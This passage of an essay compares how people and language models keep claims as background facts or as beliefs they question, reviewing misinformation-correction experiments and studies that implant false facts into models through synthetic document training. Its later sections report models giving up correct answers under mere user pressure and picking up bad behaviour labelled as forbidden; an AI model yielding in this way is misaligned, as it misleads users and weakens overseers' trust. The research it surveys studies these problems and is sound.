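Johnson and Seifert asked whether the difficulty was in editing memory. A reader may draw many conclusions from the paint before the correction arrives, then withdraw the original claim but fail to trace them all. Justification records solve this problem in a program. If it were the main problem for people too, the delayed group should have done worse than the immediate group, since it had far more time to draw conclusions, but it did no worse. Readers in the immediate group learned that there was no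 paint before they learned about the explosions or the toxic fumes, so they had little to explain with the paint before the correction. Johnson and Seifert inferred that people also go back to a discredited claim after the correction and draw new conclusions from it. They acknowledged that they hadn't directly measured what the immediate group inferred before the correction.

The results look like a clear case of people reasoning with a claim as fact even though they know it has been corrected. These readers could say that the police had corrected the report of paint in the closet, but when asked why the fire had spread so quickly, some still answered as if the paint had been there. One said, "Oil fires are hard to put out." Bendaña and Mandelbaum think these readers believed both the original claim and the correction, because they used both in their inferences.

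But several of the questions ask only for a possible cause. Someone who answers "burning paint" may be offering the best guess the story allows, without taking it as a fact that there was any paint. She may also doubt the correction. The police had already been wrong once about the closet, so a reader could reasonably think it might have held some paint after all. Her belief about the paint would then be one she reasons about and holds with moderate confidence.

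Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false*, repeated the experiment online in French with 44 participants. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four answers according to how plausible they found each. Those who had read the corrected claim gave 21.7 points out of 60 to answers involving the paint and cylinders, compared with 15.8 in the control group. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations (d = 0.69), but with so few participants, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.08 to 1.29. In the 1994 experiment, the difference was 1.52 standard deviations.

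A 2019 study by Connor Desai and Reimers makes Johnson and Seifert's original result harder to interpret. Its control group never read that there was paint in the closet, but did read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and cylinders had been empty. These participants mentioned the paint as often as those who had first read the false claim. The correction may have removed all the influence of that claim, or a correction that names the paint may be enough to make people think of it. In the second case, some of the difference Johnson and Seifert found arose because their control group had read nothing about paint, and that part of the difference is little evidence of whether anyone still believed the claim.

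### How much survives a correction

Two meta-analyses, which each combine the results of many studies, found that corrections don't entirely remove the effect of misinformation, but their estimates of the remaining effect differ by a factor of at least seven. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a small remaining effect, a correlation of 0.05, which is equivalent to a d of about 0.1. *Debunking* (Chan and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples with a similar total number of participants and found a d between 0.75 and 1.06.

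A dispute about scientific misinformation shows how much such numbers depend on what researchers compare. In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín reported that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, not successful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this result, a d of 0.11, came from combining answers to two different questions:

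- How much does a correction help? To find out, researchers compare people who read the false claim and a correction with people who read only the false claim.
- How much of the false claim's influence is left? Here they compare people who read the claim and the correction with people who read neither.

Chan and Albarracín had pooled the influence that corrections removed with the influence that remained, giving the second a negative sign. A result near zero therefore means that corrections removed about as much influence as they left, not that they did nothing. In a reply to their critics, Chan and Albarracín (2025) report the first effect separately as d = 0.39, with a margin of about 0.11 either way. They defend the pooling partly on the grounds that only 28 percent of the experiments had measured both effects.

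They also found signs that both effects are smaller than published studies suggest. Studies in which a correction failed seem to be missing from research on corrections, and studies in which little misinformation persisted seem to be missing from research on persistence. Persistence research tests whether a claim still influences people after they learn it is false, and the missing studies suggest that it does so less than the published experiments imply.

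### Forgotten at the moment, or never fitted in?

Most readers in the warehouse experiment could recall the correction, so they must have stored it. Psychologists have two main explanations of why they didn't use it. One is that the correction doesn't come to mind at the right moment. As Laurent and colleagues describe this view, a related question can automatically bring the false claim back from memory, while the correction takes effort to retrieve. For example, a question about toxic fumes makes you think of paint before you remember that the closet was empty.

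The other explanation is that readers never fit the correction into their account of the event. They build a mental model of the fire in which the paint explains the explosions and the fumes, and the correction removes the paint without offering another cause. Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, report the suggestion that readers prefer an inconsistent account to an incomplete one.

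The second explanation predicts that a false claim will persist mainly when it explains something, and that a new explanation will help people give it up. Johnson and Seifert found both in 1994. Mentioning the paint without making it a cause of the fire didn't have the same effect. When the correction included another cause, such as arson, the false claim stopped influencing readers' answers. Later studies have usually found that an alternative cause reduces the false claim's influence but doesn't eliminate it.

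Other findings fit the first explanation at least as well. Repeating the correction helps, which makes sense if people have trouble recalling it. According to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), a detailed warning beforehand also helps, and the effect occurs even in people who remember the retraction well. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well if they come late, or if people have heard the false claim several times or from a credible source. Corrections work better if they come from whoever made the false claim. Walter and Tukachinsky take these results to support theories of mental models, but most of the results don't rule out problems with retrieval.

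The success of alternative causes doesn't show whether readers keep citing the paint because they lack another cause or because they aren't thinking of the correction. "Arson" supplies the missing cause, but it also comes to mind as easily as "paint" when someone asks what caused the explosions. A clearer test would remind readers of the correction immediately before each question, without giving them another cause. They should then stop citing the paint if they simply hadn't been thinking of the correction, but many should still cite it if they had been missing a cause.

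The two explanations may also describe stages of one process. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* outlines the knowledge revision theory, which has five principles. People store both true and false information, and related material activates either kind automatically. They can connect old information with new only when both are active together. They then have to integrate the two, and afterward the new information competes with the old. On this theory, a correction that people never integrate is less likely to come to mind later.

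The two explanations have different implications for the distinction between background facts and reasoned-about beliefs. A reader who doesn't think of the correction is using the paint as a background fact while she explains the fire. A reader who has no other cause to offer may know that the claim about the paint is doubtful and use it anyway. Her attitude is then closer to what Cohen calls acceptance, like the builder's working assumption about prices.

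### Do people believe whatever they understand?

In all these experiments, participants had some reason to accept the false claim when they first met it. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues went further and suggested that people don't need a reason to accept a claim. On the view they traced to Descartes, people first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept or reject it. On the view they traced to Spinoza, understanding a claim already involves believing it, and rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort.

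Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) had participants learn invented vocabulary from sentences such as "A monishna is a star". After each sentence, the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials a tone then sounded, and participants had to press a button, which interrupted their processing of the label. The interruption barely affected how well they later remembered true sentences as true. But they remembered false sentences as false only 35 percent of the time after an interruption, compared with 55 percent without one, and many of their errors were calling a false sentence true.

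In 1993 Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone asked participants to recommend prison sentences after reading crime reports in which false statements appeared in red. Participants who had to search for digits while reading recommended about 11 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and about 6 when they made it seem less serious. For participants who could concentrate, the difference was about one year.

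Mandelbaum (2010), in *The Architecture of Belief*, defends an even stronger thesis, that nobody can entertain a proposition without believing it. He argues that we find out what we believe by observing our own behavior, not by introspection, so feeling that we are considering an idea with an open mind doesn't show that we don't believe it. He also argues that automatic believing would explain much else, such as anchoring, in which an arbitrary number that someone has just considered pulls their estimate toward it. How well this argument supports his thesis depends on how well rival explanations account for the same effects. Mandelbaum says he would bet that his proposal is false, like every other proposal about the architecture of the mind, but he thinks it is closer to the truth than its competitors.

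In their later paper, Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite further evidence. In a 1985 study by Wegner and colleagues, participants used false information in their inferences even though the experimenters had told them beforehand that it was false. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that people rate a statement as truer if they have read it before, even when they know it is false. After reading that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, participants were more inclined to call this true, although they could correctly name the kilt when asked. But repetition makes a sentence easier to read, and people tend to take ease of reading as a sign of truth. The participants may have judged the sentence by how easily it read, without consulting what they knew, in which case they needn't have stored a belief about saris.

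Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) explained Gilbert's results differently. Learning that "a monishna is a star" is false tells you almost nothing about what a monishna is, so if an interruption makes you forget that the sentence was false, you remember little except the sentence itself. But if you learn that "this man owns a television" is false, you can form a definite idea of him as someone without one. When Hasson and colleagues used statements that were informative if false, interruption didn't make participants more likely to remember false statements as true.

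Later studies have found other limits. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) showed that people who already know a lot about a subject can reject false statements about it even while distracted. In a preregistered study, Vorms and colleagues (2022) repeated the vocabulary experiment with both plausible and implausible sentences. The bias toward "true" disappeared for implausible sentences, which distracted participants tended to treat as false. But in experiments with crime reports, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) found that statements marked as false influenced people's judgments even without distraction.

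It seems likely that people often treat a plausible claim as true when they forget how it was labeled. This is a weaker conclusion than that people believe everything they understand. A memory test also can't show what someone believed when they read a claim, because a person who suspended judgment and later guessed "true" would give the same answer as one who had believed it.

If Gilbert is right, Mary can't think that Peter believes the Earth is flat without believing it herself, at least for a moment. Contrary to what Sperber says, the words around the claim wouldn't keep it separate from her own beliefs, and she would have to correct the belief afterward. Sperber's description of doubt would then fit only her state after the correction. Disquotational incontinence would be nearly true, with cases like Lisa's as exceptions.

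If the critics are right, people can do what Sperber's account requires and keep a claim inside its context without storing it as a plain fact. But their experiments don't show how often people do this with claims that somebody vouches for. Researchers have mostly tested claims labeled "false", whereas you have every reason to believe the railway employee's answer. To find out whether you had stored the time as a plain fact, an experimenter would have to discredit him afterward, and preferably wait until you had forgotten where the time came from.

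### Old theories beneath learned ones

The claims in these experiments, such as the one about paint in the closet, were new to the participants, whereas people spend years relying on everyday theories about how the world works. Children tend to think that the sun goes around the Earth and that only things that move by themselves are alive, and at school they learn otherwise.

Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel (2012) tested whether the early theories persist in adults. They asked 150 college students to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. The statements came from ten areas, ranging from astronomy to fractions. Half had the same answer under the intuitive and scientific theories, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and the rest had different answers, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". In all ten areas, students were slower and less accurate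 on the statements where the theories disagreed, even though the two kinds were similar in form.

Experts show traces of the same conflict. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009) found that biology professors took longer to classify plants as living things than to classify animals as living things. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) found that physical scientists at leading American universities more often accepted explanations that give nature a purpose, such as that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe, when they had to answer quickly.

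Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that scientific knowledge suppresses earlier intuitions without replacing them. On this reading, a student still treats her childhood theory as a background fact, while she holds the scientific theory as a belief she knows she learned. She takes longer to answer correctly because she has to hold back her first response. This would also explain why people who know that the Earth is round still picture a straight flight across the Atlantic.

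The studies show that a wrong answer remains easily available to people who know the right one, but a delay of a fraction of a second doesn't show that they have stored a wrong theory. The sun visibly crosses the sky every day, so a person could form the intuitive answer afresh each time she is asked, even if she had kept nothing from childhood. Familiar wording may also interfere by itself, since people hear of the sun rising and setting far more often than of the Earth revolving around it. Whether the wrong answer is a surviving belief depends on whether people would also use it to make plans, which true-false judgments don't measure.

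Conditioning is a simpler case in which old learning clearly survives. Suppose a dog learns in one room to expect food at the sound of a bell, and then hears the bell many times in a second room without getting any food. Eventually it stops salivating. When it goes back to the first room, the bell makes it salivate again. Bendaña and Mandelbaum report that such responses have returned after as many as 160 trials of unlearning, and sometimes in the same room after enough time has passed. They explain this by proposing that the mind stores redundant copies of what it learned in separate fragments, and that the new experience changes only one of them. They suggest that training against prejudice often wears off for the same reason.

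If something like this happens with human theories, a student who gives the scientific answer in an exam could go back to the intuitive one in her kitchen. The dog's case involved no reasoning, so it also shows that old expectations can return after new experience changes them, as they can after argument does.

### "Think" and "believe"

Researchers also study the two ways of holding something true by looking at how people describe each other's attitudes. Heiphetz, Landers and Van Leeuwen examined large collections of English texts and found that writers tend to use "believe" for religious claims and "think" for matters of fact. Participants who filled in a missing verb did the same. For example, someone *believes* that God exists but *thinks* that there is a lake bigger than Lake Michigan. The aspirin stories that Westra cites extend this result, because the claim stayed the same and the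 verb changed with the reason for holding it.

Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann (2021) ran similar sentence-completion tasks in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu, each in a local language. In all five places, people used different verbs for religious and matter-of-fact beliefs, even when only the surrounding story differed. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be just a quirk of English, and it supports Van Leeuwen's claim that people recognize a difference between religious credence and factual belief.

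These studies measure how people talk about attitudes, and people could mark a difference in speech that doesn't exist in the mind. People's choice of verb may depend on something else that sets religious claims apart, such as how much others dispute them or how closely they concern a person's identity. Speakers in many communities could have learned the same convention because religion raises the same social questions everywhere.

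Neither verb matches the distinction between background facts and beliefs you reason about. If you say you *think* the last train is at 11:45, it may be because you have begun to wonder about it. While the time is still a background fact for you, you are more likely to say "It's at 11:45," with no verb of attitude.

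## What language models take as fact, and what they can question

Researchers can control much of what a language model is trained on and inspect much of how it stores that information. They can train a model on a false claim, challenge the claim afterward, and measure what changes in the model's answers and internal calculations. Psychologists can't do this as fully with people, because they can't control everything a participant has read before an experiment or inspect how she stored it.

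A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, predicts text. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Many layers of calculation then update each list using information from earlier tokens. From the results, the model calculates a probability for every token that might come next. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana". To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

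### Weights and context

The information in a model's answers comes from its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model calculates. During training, the model predicts how a passage continues, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. After a company releases a model, the weights normally stay fixed. The context is the text the model is currently working on, including its instructions, the user's messages, any pasted documents, and what the model has written so far. A new conversation starts with a new context but the same weights.

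Suppose you ask a model when the last Sunday train to Oxford leaves. If its training text included old timetables, it may answer "11:45" and have no record of which document the time came from. If you paste in a current timetable first, the context contains both the time and its source.

It is tempting to conclude that a model's weights hold its background facts, while the claims in its context are the ones it reasons about. This is partly right. If you tell the model that a certain website used to publish wrong train times, it usually can't trace its own "11:45" back to that website, any more than you can trace yours to the railway employee. But the mapping confuses where information is stored with how the model uses it. All four combinations occur, as an example about baking shows (most cakes bake at about 350°F):

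| | Used without comment | Treated as a claim |
|---|---|---|
| From the weights | The model writes 350°F into a recipe | Asked whether 350°F is right, the model lists reasons for and against |
| From the context | Its instructions give 450°F, and it writes code for an oven that heats to 450°F | It compares the 450°F in its instructions with what most recipes recommend |

"Treated as a claim" here means only that the model's output discusses the claim's source, support or truth. This leaves open whether anything in the model resembles what a person does when considering a claim.

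A model can also bring information from its weights into its context by writing out its reasoning before it answers. It can then examine that information like any other text.

### When to credit a model with beliefs

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that a language model might keep track of what is true because this helps it predict text. They compare this to natural selection, which favors reproduction yet produced people who keep track of the truth in many matters, because doing so helped them reproduce. Some researchers doubt that a program can believe anything if all it does is predict the next word, but Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the way it reaches the goal. They leave open whether any model actually keeps track of the truth.

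We can find out what a person believes by offering her bets, but a model has no use for money. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, which would be a way for the model to mark a sentence as true or false and use the mark in working out what to write. They set four requirements, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

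- **Accuracy:** The marks should be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** They should fit together logically and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** The same kind of mark should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** The model should rely on the marks when it produces its output.

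Accuracy alone isn't enough. Researchers look for the marks with a probe, a small program that takes the model's internal numbers and predicts whether a sentence is true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's probes did this very well, but their test sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes must have picked up a property that only coincided with truth in the original sentences. Many properties can coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners.

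Researchers can test whether a model uses a candidate mark by changing it and observing how the model's behavior changes. If they switch the mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, a model that relies on it should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark have run a simpler version of this test, altering the marks and checking whether the model got worse at judging sentences true or false. They also found that the marks can differ between positive and negated statements about the same cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

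This account also avoids Sperber's regress of labels because it requires the model to use the label. If the model's calculations already depend on the first label, it doesn't need a second.

The four requirements are a test for whether a model believes something, but they don't separate background facts from beliefs the model reasons about. A model could mark a sentence as true and then either use it as a premise or debate it. Herrmann and Levinstein also set no requirement for how beliefs should change over time. They do distinguish between training, which can change the weights, and new information in a conversation, which can change the model's answers until the conversation ends.

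### Training on documents that deny their own claims

In May 2026 Harry Mayne and colleagues published *Negation Neglect*, a study of what happens when language models are trained on claims labeled as false. Penman (2026) describes one of their main examples in *Epistemic Goggles*. The researchers trained models on about 10,000 invented documents in which the pop star Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. In some, Reddit users argued about whether he should have spent £4 million on a training facility. Before and after each document, the researchers added strongly worded statements that its claims were entirely untrue. After training, the models answered as if Sheeran had won.

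When similar documents and warnings are in their context, models recognize the story as false. So they can understand such warnings, but they fail to retain them from training.

Penman repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, and added other invented subjects. He counted how often its answers treated the false content as false. An answer failed even if it only went along with the story, for instance by making up opening hours for a dentist who doesn't exist.

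| Subject of the documents | Trained without warnings | Trained with warnings | Trained without warnings, using Penman's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeran's gold medal | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| An invented dentist | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% | 94% |

The warnings made no consistent difference. The 30 percent for the dentist is uncertain by 20 points either way. The dentist and the novelists are especially informative because the model had no prior information about them. Apart from some general reason to doubt the story, the warning was its only evidence that they weren't real.

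Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues attribute the result to a bias in training, which tends to push a model toward representing claims as true. Some settings of the weights would store the claim together with its warning, but these are unstable, and further training moves the model away from them. Penman suggests that length may also contribute, since the warning takes up a few sentences and the story around it fills the rest of the document. Mayne and colleagues found the same effect with behavior. A model trained on examples of bad behavior labeled as forbidden picked up the behavior almost as often as a model trained on the same examples without labels.

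This looks like an extreme case of disquotational incontinence, the supposed habit of storing every vouched-for claim as plain fact, though Penman doesn't make the comparison. Here the context denies the claim instead of supporting it, but training still drops the context. That is closer to Gilbert's suggestion that people first believe whatever they understand and reject it only afterward, except that the model never comes to reject the claim.

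Disquotation is an inference a person makes from a single belief, whereas training makes many tiny adjustments over thousands of documents. Most readers in the warehouse experiments could also recall the correction, but Penman's trained models mostly answered even direct questions about the claim as if there had been no warning.

The apparent source of a claim can also affect what a model learns from it. Penman cites a study by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues in which models learned to give more weight to information that seemed to come from a reliable source. This suggests that weights can store more than plain claims, but writing "this is false" around a document is still an unreliable way to get a model to store the document's claim as false.

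### Changing what training stores

Penman's remedy leaves the documents alone and changes how the model learns from them. For each document, the training program calculates how to adjust the weights. Penman added a set of small networks, which he calls Goggles, that alter this adjustment before the program applies it. He built them in three steps:

1. A copy of the model answered questions about invented claims while a statement that the claims were fictional was in its context. It does this well, so its answers could serve as a standard.
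2. A second copy trained on the documents without the statement, with Goggles altering each adjustment.
3. Penman changed the Goggles until the second copy's answers resembled the first copy's.

He could then use the same Goggles on documents about new subjects, and the last column of the table shows the results. The trained model did about as well as before on two general tests of knowledge, and the effect lasted through further training that pushed the model back toward the claim.

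In another version, the model learned that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had planted the documents as a test. It mentioned Redwood in 79 percent of the answers that rejected the claim about the dentist but in only 10 percent of those that rejected Sheeran's medal, where fewer questions brought up the false claim. It never mentioned Redwood when a question was unrelated to the planted material.

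This is closer to what Sperber describes, because the model now appears to store "Redwood planted the claim that..." rather than the bare claim. But it may only have learned when to produce sentences about Redwood. To test this, someone could tell the model in a conversation that the dentist is real and that Redwood labeled his documents by mistake. If the model stores the claim inside the statement about Redwood, it should then be more likely to accept the claim.

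Penman tested the method on only one model, and building the Goggles for a single model and message took about 12 hours on 16 specialized processors. The Goggles stop working if later training makes smaller adjustments than they were built for. An existing method trains the model on sample answers about each subject. A model trained this way resisted the Sheeran story 95 percent of the time and the dentist story 100 percent, but every subject needs new questions and answers.

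### How deeply does an implanted fact go?

A model might repeat a false claim without using it for anything else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how far the effects of a false claim extend. They used 24 false facts of four kinds:

- **Events after the model's training data ends:** Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025.
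- **Earlier events:** The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV league in 2022.
- **Subtle technical errors:** Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- **Obvious errors:** Gravity follows an inverse-cube law.

The researchers implanted most of the facts one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, using three methods. The first, prompting, puts the claim in the context. Another language model wrote 20 instructions meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best. The second, mechanistic editing, changes specific parts of the weights to replace one answer with another, such as 350°F with 450°F. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model further on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents from a world where the claim is true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

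To test generality, Slocum and colleagues gave the models tasks that depended on the false fact without mentioning it. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, a model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. A second language model judged whether each answer fit the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either.

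Prompting and document training both led models to use the false fact in these tasks, although less so when the error was obvious. In one case, a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Mechanistic editing often produced one consequence of the fact without the others. A person can likewise learn to say "the train is now at 11:15" and still leave for the station at the old time.

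A fact's spread to its implications may be less impressive than it looks, because Slocum and colleagues based their training documents on a detailed description that included some of those implications. A model may therefore have been trained on a consequence rather than inferred it. They also found that varied documents spread a fact further than paraphrases of the same description did, which fits either explanation. A stricter test would exclude a particular implication from all the documents and check whether the model still applies it.

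### Using a law and calling it false

The next tests challenged the implanted facts. The researchers told the models that someone had just trained them on something false and that they should answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text based on the false fact, and had a second model argue against that fact over four turns.

Models often gave up claims implanted by prompting but mostly kept those implanted by document training. The document-trained models sometimes tried to convince their opponent, citing details from the invented documents. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. Slocum and colleagues tested this on six of the facts with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to write out its reasoning, allowing up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. Once an early step favored one answer, true or false, the model rarely switched to the other. So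 even when a model had written a claim from its weights into its context, where it could have examined the claim, it usually continued to reason from it.

Gravity follows an inverse-square law, so if you double the distance between two bodies, the force falls to a quarter. Under an inverse-cube law, it would fall to an eighth. The model trained on documents about the false inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked the model to criticize a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false.

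The model used the inverse-cube law when asked to calculate something, but rejected it when asked to judge the law. This is very similar to how a person stops accepting a background fact, such as the straight flight path across the Atlantic, when she considers it.

The result has at least three possible explanations. First, training may have added the false law without removing the true one, with different tasks bringing out different laws. This would resemble the fragmented storage that Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose for human memory. Second, the model may have had one confused store of information about gravity and worked out a new answer each time. Third, the request itself may have changed the answer. Asking what is wrong with a text suggests that something is, and a law that conflicts with almost every physics book is the obvious candidate.

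Researchers could test the third explanation by asking the same model to find the error in a text that correctly states the inverse-square law. If the model labels that law false as well, it is only complying with the request. If it labels only the false law as false but still uses that law in calculations, it becomes more likely that the model stores both laws.

### What probes can and can't show

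Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internal activations to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied them to the implanted claims. After either prompting or document training, the probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the corresponding real fact as false, except for the most obvious errors.

This is surprising in the case of prompting, because the model had often abandoned those claims when questioned. It seems to have treated them as premises it could set aside, somewhat as the lawyer treats her client's innocence. If so, an ordinary truth probe may detect what a model is currently treating as true, and therefore can't distinguish what Cohen calls acceptance from belief.

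In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and trained probes to tell false statements from true ones, testing each probe on a subject it hadn't been trained on. These probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods. But when the model had learned the false claims from documents, the probes missed all of those about events after its original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

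Probes can detect an implanted claim, but that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected that difference. If so, the model stored something about how it acquired the claim, but we don't know whether it could use that information to question the claim.

### Evidence and pressure in conversation

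During a conversation, a model can reach the same new answer because someone gives it evidence or merely because someone pushes. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) separates the two causes by keeping the claim fixed and varying evidence and pressure independently. In one example, the claim is that a patient should receive antibiotics. The evidence could be a relevant medical finding, and the pressure could come from a manager who wants a particular decision but adds no relevant facts.

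They compare four versions of each case: with neither, with evidence only, with pressure only and with both. The versions without evidence still contain a remark that points the same way but has no bearing on the question, and the versions without pressure mention the same person neutrally. If Y is the probability that the model gives, the two effects are:

- Evidence = ½ × [(Y_evidence − Y_neither) + (Y_both − Y_pressure)]
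- Pressure = ½ × [(Y_pressure − Y_neither) + (Y_both − Y_evidence)]

Suppose a model gives 40 percent with neither evidence nor pressure, 60 with evidence alone, 50 with pressure alone, and 75 with both. Evidence raises the answer by 20 points without pressure and 25 with it, so its average effect is 22.5 points. Pressure raises the answer by 10 points without evidence and 15 with it, so its average effect is 12.5 points. Someone who saw only the first and last answers would know that the model had moved 35 points, but not how much of that came from evidence and how much from pressure.

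Guo and Cui applied this to 36 cases with two small models, and to 12 of the cases with a third. Overall differences between the models often changed when the researchers altered the neutral comparison, the answer format or the way the model picked its words, although some patterns within a single model were stable. So it is risky to call a model open-minded or stubborn based on one test. When instructions made a model follow pressure less, this was sometimes because it had started to move in the opposite direction, so its answer still depended on the pressure.

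Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, report results for four small models. They asked each model factual questions. If it answered correctly, they told it they thought the answer was something else and asked whether it was sure. If it answered wrongly, they gave it a reference note supporting the correct answer. In another version, they presented the same note as the user's opinion.

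| Model | Gave up a correct answer under pressure | Corrected an error after a reference note | Corrected an error after the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The last two columns show that the models responded to a claim's apparent source as well as its content. We would expect this if the words around a claim affect how the models use it. Responding to the source can be reasonable, because a reference note is usually more reliable than a stranger's opinion.

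A user who says she thinks the answer is something else is also giving weak evidence that it is. But this hardly justifies giving up a correct answer most of the time, as both Llama models did. The first two columns also cover different questions, because a model must start with a correct answer to give it up under pressure, and with a wrong one to be corrected by evidence. A model may be less sure of its wrong answers, so we can't simply compare the columns to see whether it responds more to pressure or to evidence.

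Ma and colleagues then tried to train the models to resist pressure, which often made them worse at learning from evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which Llama-3.1 gave up correct answers fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected errors also fell, by 53.7 points with reference notes and 48.9 with user opinions. Training for both goals at once only partly solved the problem. They found that many of the same internal components contribute both to giving up correct answers and to correcting errors, which may be why it is hard to reduce one without the other.

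In *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested six models over several turns of persuasion and found that models abandoned their answers sooner when they also had to state their confidence. A confidence score attaches a number to a claim without giving a reason for it, and perhaps it mainly makes the claim look negotiable. When the smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, changed its answer, it did so at the first persuasive message in 82.5 percent of cases.

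Other tests compare models with people or with the rules of probability. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had eight models judge whether an argument should change someone's mind, and their judgments agreed only slightly with what people had reported. Some models were too resistant and others too receptive. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judged a defendant over three rounds of evidence, and the order of the evidence affected their verdicts. Conditionalization gives the same final credence whatever order the evidence comes in, so these models weren't following it.

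Most of the models in these experiments are small or several generations old, because researchers can download and alter them. The rates may be quite different in the largest current models, but the method of separating evidence from pressure applies to those models too.

### Whose belief is it?

To reason about beliefs, a model also has to keep somebody else's belief separate from what it treats as fact. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues designed a test of this called KaBLE, which has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks (*Belief in the Machine*, 2024). In 2025 they reported results for 24 models in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*. In one KaBLE task, a user says she believes something and then asks whether she believes it. If she says she believes the Earth is flat, the right answer is that she does, even though the Earth is round.

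All the models had trouble with users' false beliefs. GPT-4o was right 98.2 percent of the time when the user's belief was true but only 64.4 percent when it was false. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent. The models did better when the false belief belonged to a third person.

Mary had to keep Peter's claim about the flat Earth out of her own data. These models made the reverse mistake, because what they treated as fact about the Earth changed their answers about what the user believed. But they did better on questions about a third person's beliefs, which suggests that they could represent a false belief. When a user says she believes something false, a model may take her question as a request to check the claim, since companies train models to correct misinformation. A person might also reply "Well, it isn't flat" without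 being confused about what you believe. Such an answer is unhelpful, but it doesn't show that the model can't distinguish what the user believes from what is true.

Both models are also old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The distinction matters more as chatbots start to keep records of their users over months. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested whether seven models could follow a user's changing opinions over 10 to 50 conversations. Models that adapted strongly to the user tended to drift with her opinions, while those that kept closer to the facts missed some of the times she had good reason to change her mind.

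### Can a model update a single belief?

In *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (September 2026), the computer scientist Tommaso Soru argues that language models are the wrong kind of system for managing beliefs. He proposes storing each claim separately, with a fixed identity, a probability and a record of its source. In his example, a security program sees a person with a box at the gate at 10 p.m. and has to decide whether the person is a courier or a burglar. If the household has canceled its order, the program changes one probability, and a delivery automatically becomes less likely.

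His case against relying on language models alone runs roughly as follows:

1. To forecast, plan and do science at a superhuman level, a system has to isolate a belief, find its source, update it and apply it to everything that follows from it.
2. Language models store knowledge as statistical associations between pieces of text.
3. In such a store, confidence belongs to a particular wording rather than to a claim, and a system can only approximate what follows from the claim by looking for similar text.
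4. So language models can't reach superhuman intelligence unless something organizes their knowledge into claims with coherent probabilities.

Some of the evidence supports Soru. Mechanistic editing, which tries to change one belief directly, did badly in tests by Slocum and colleagues. Document training worked better, but it took 40,000 documents to change one fact, and the model taught the false law of gravity still gave conflicting answers. Negation Neglect also shows that training can lose the information about a claim's status that Soru wants to keep.

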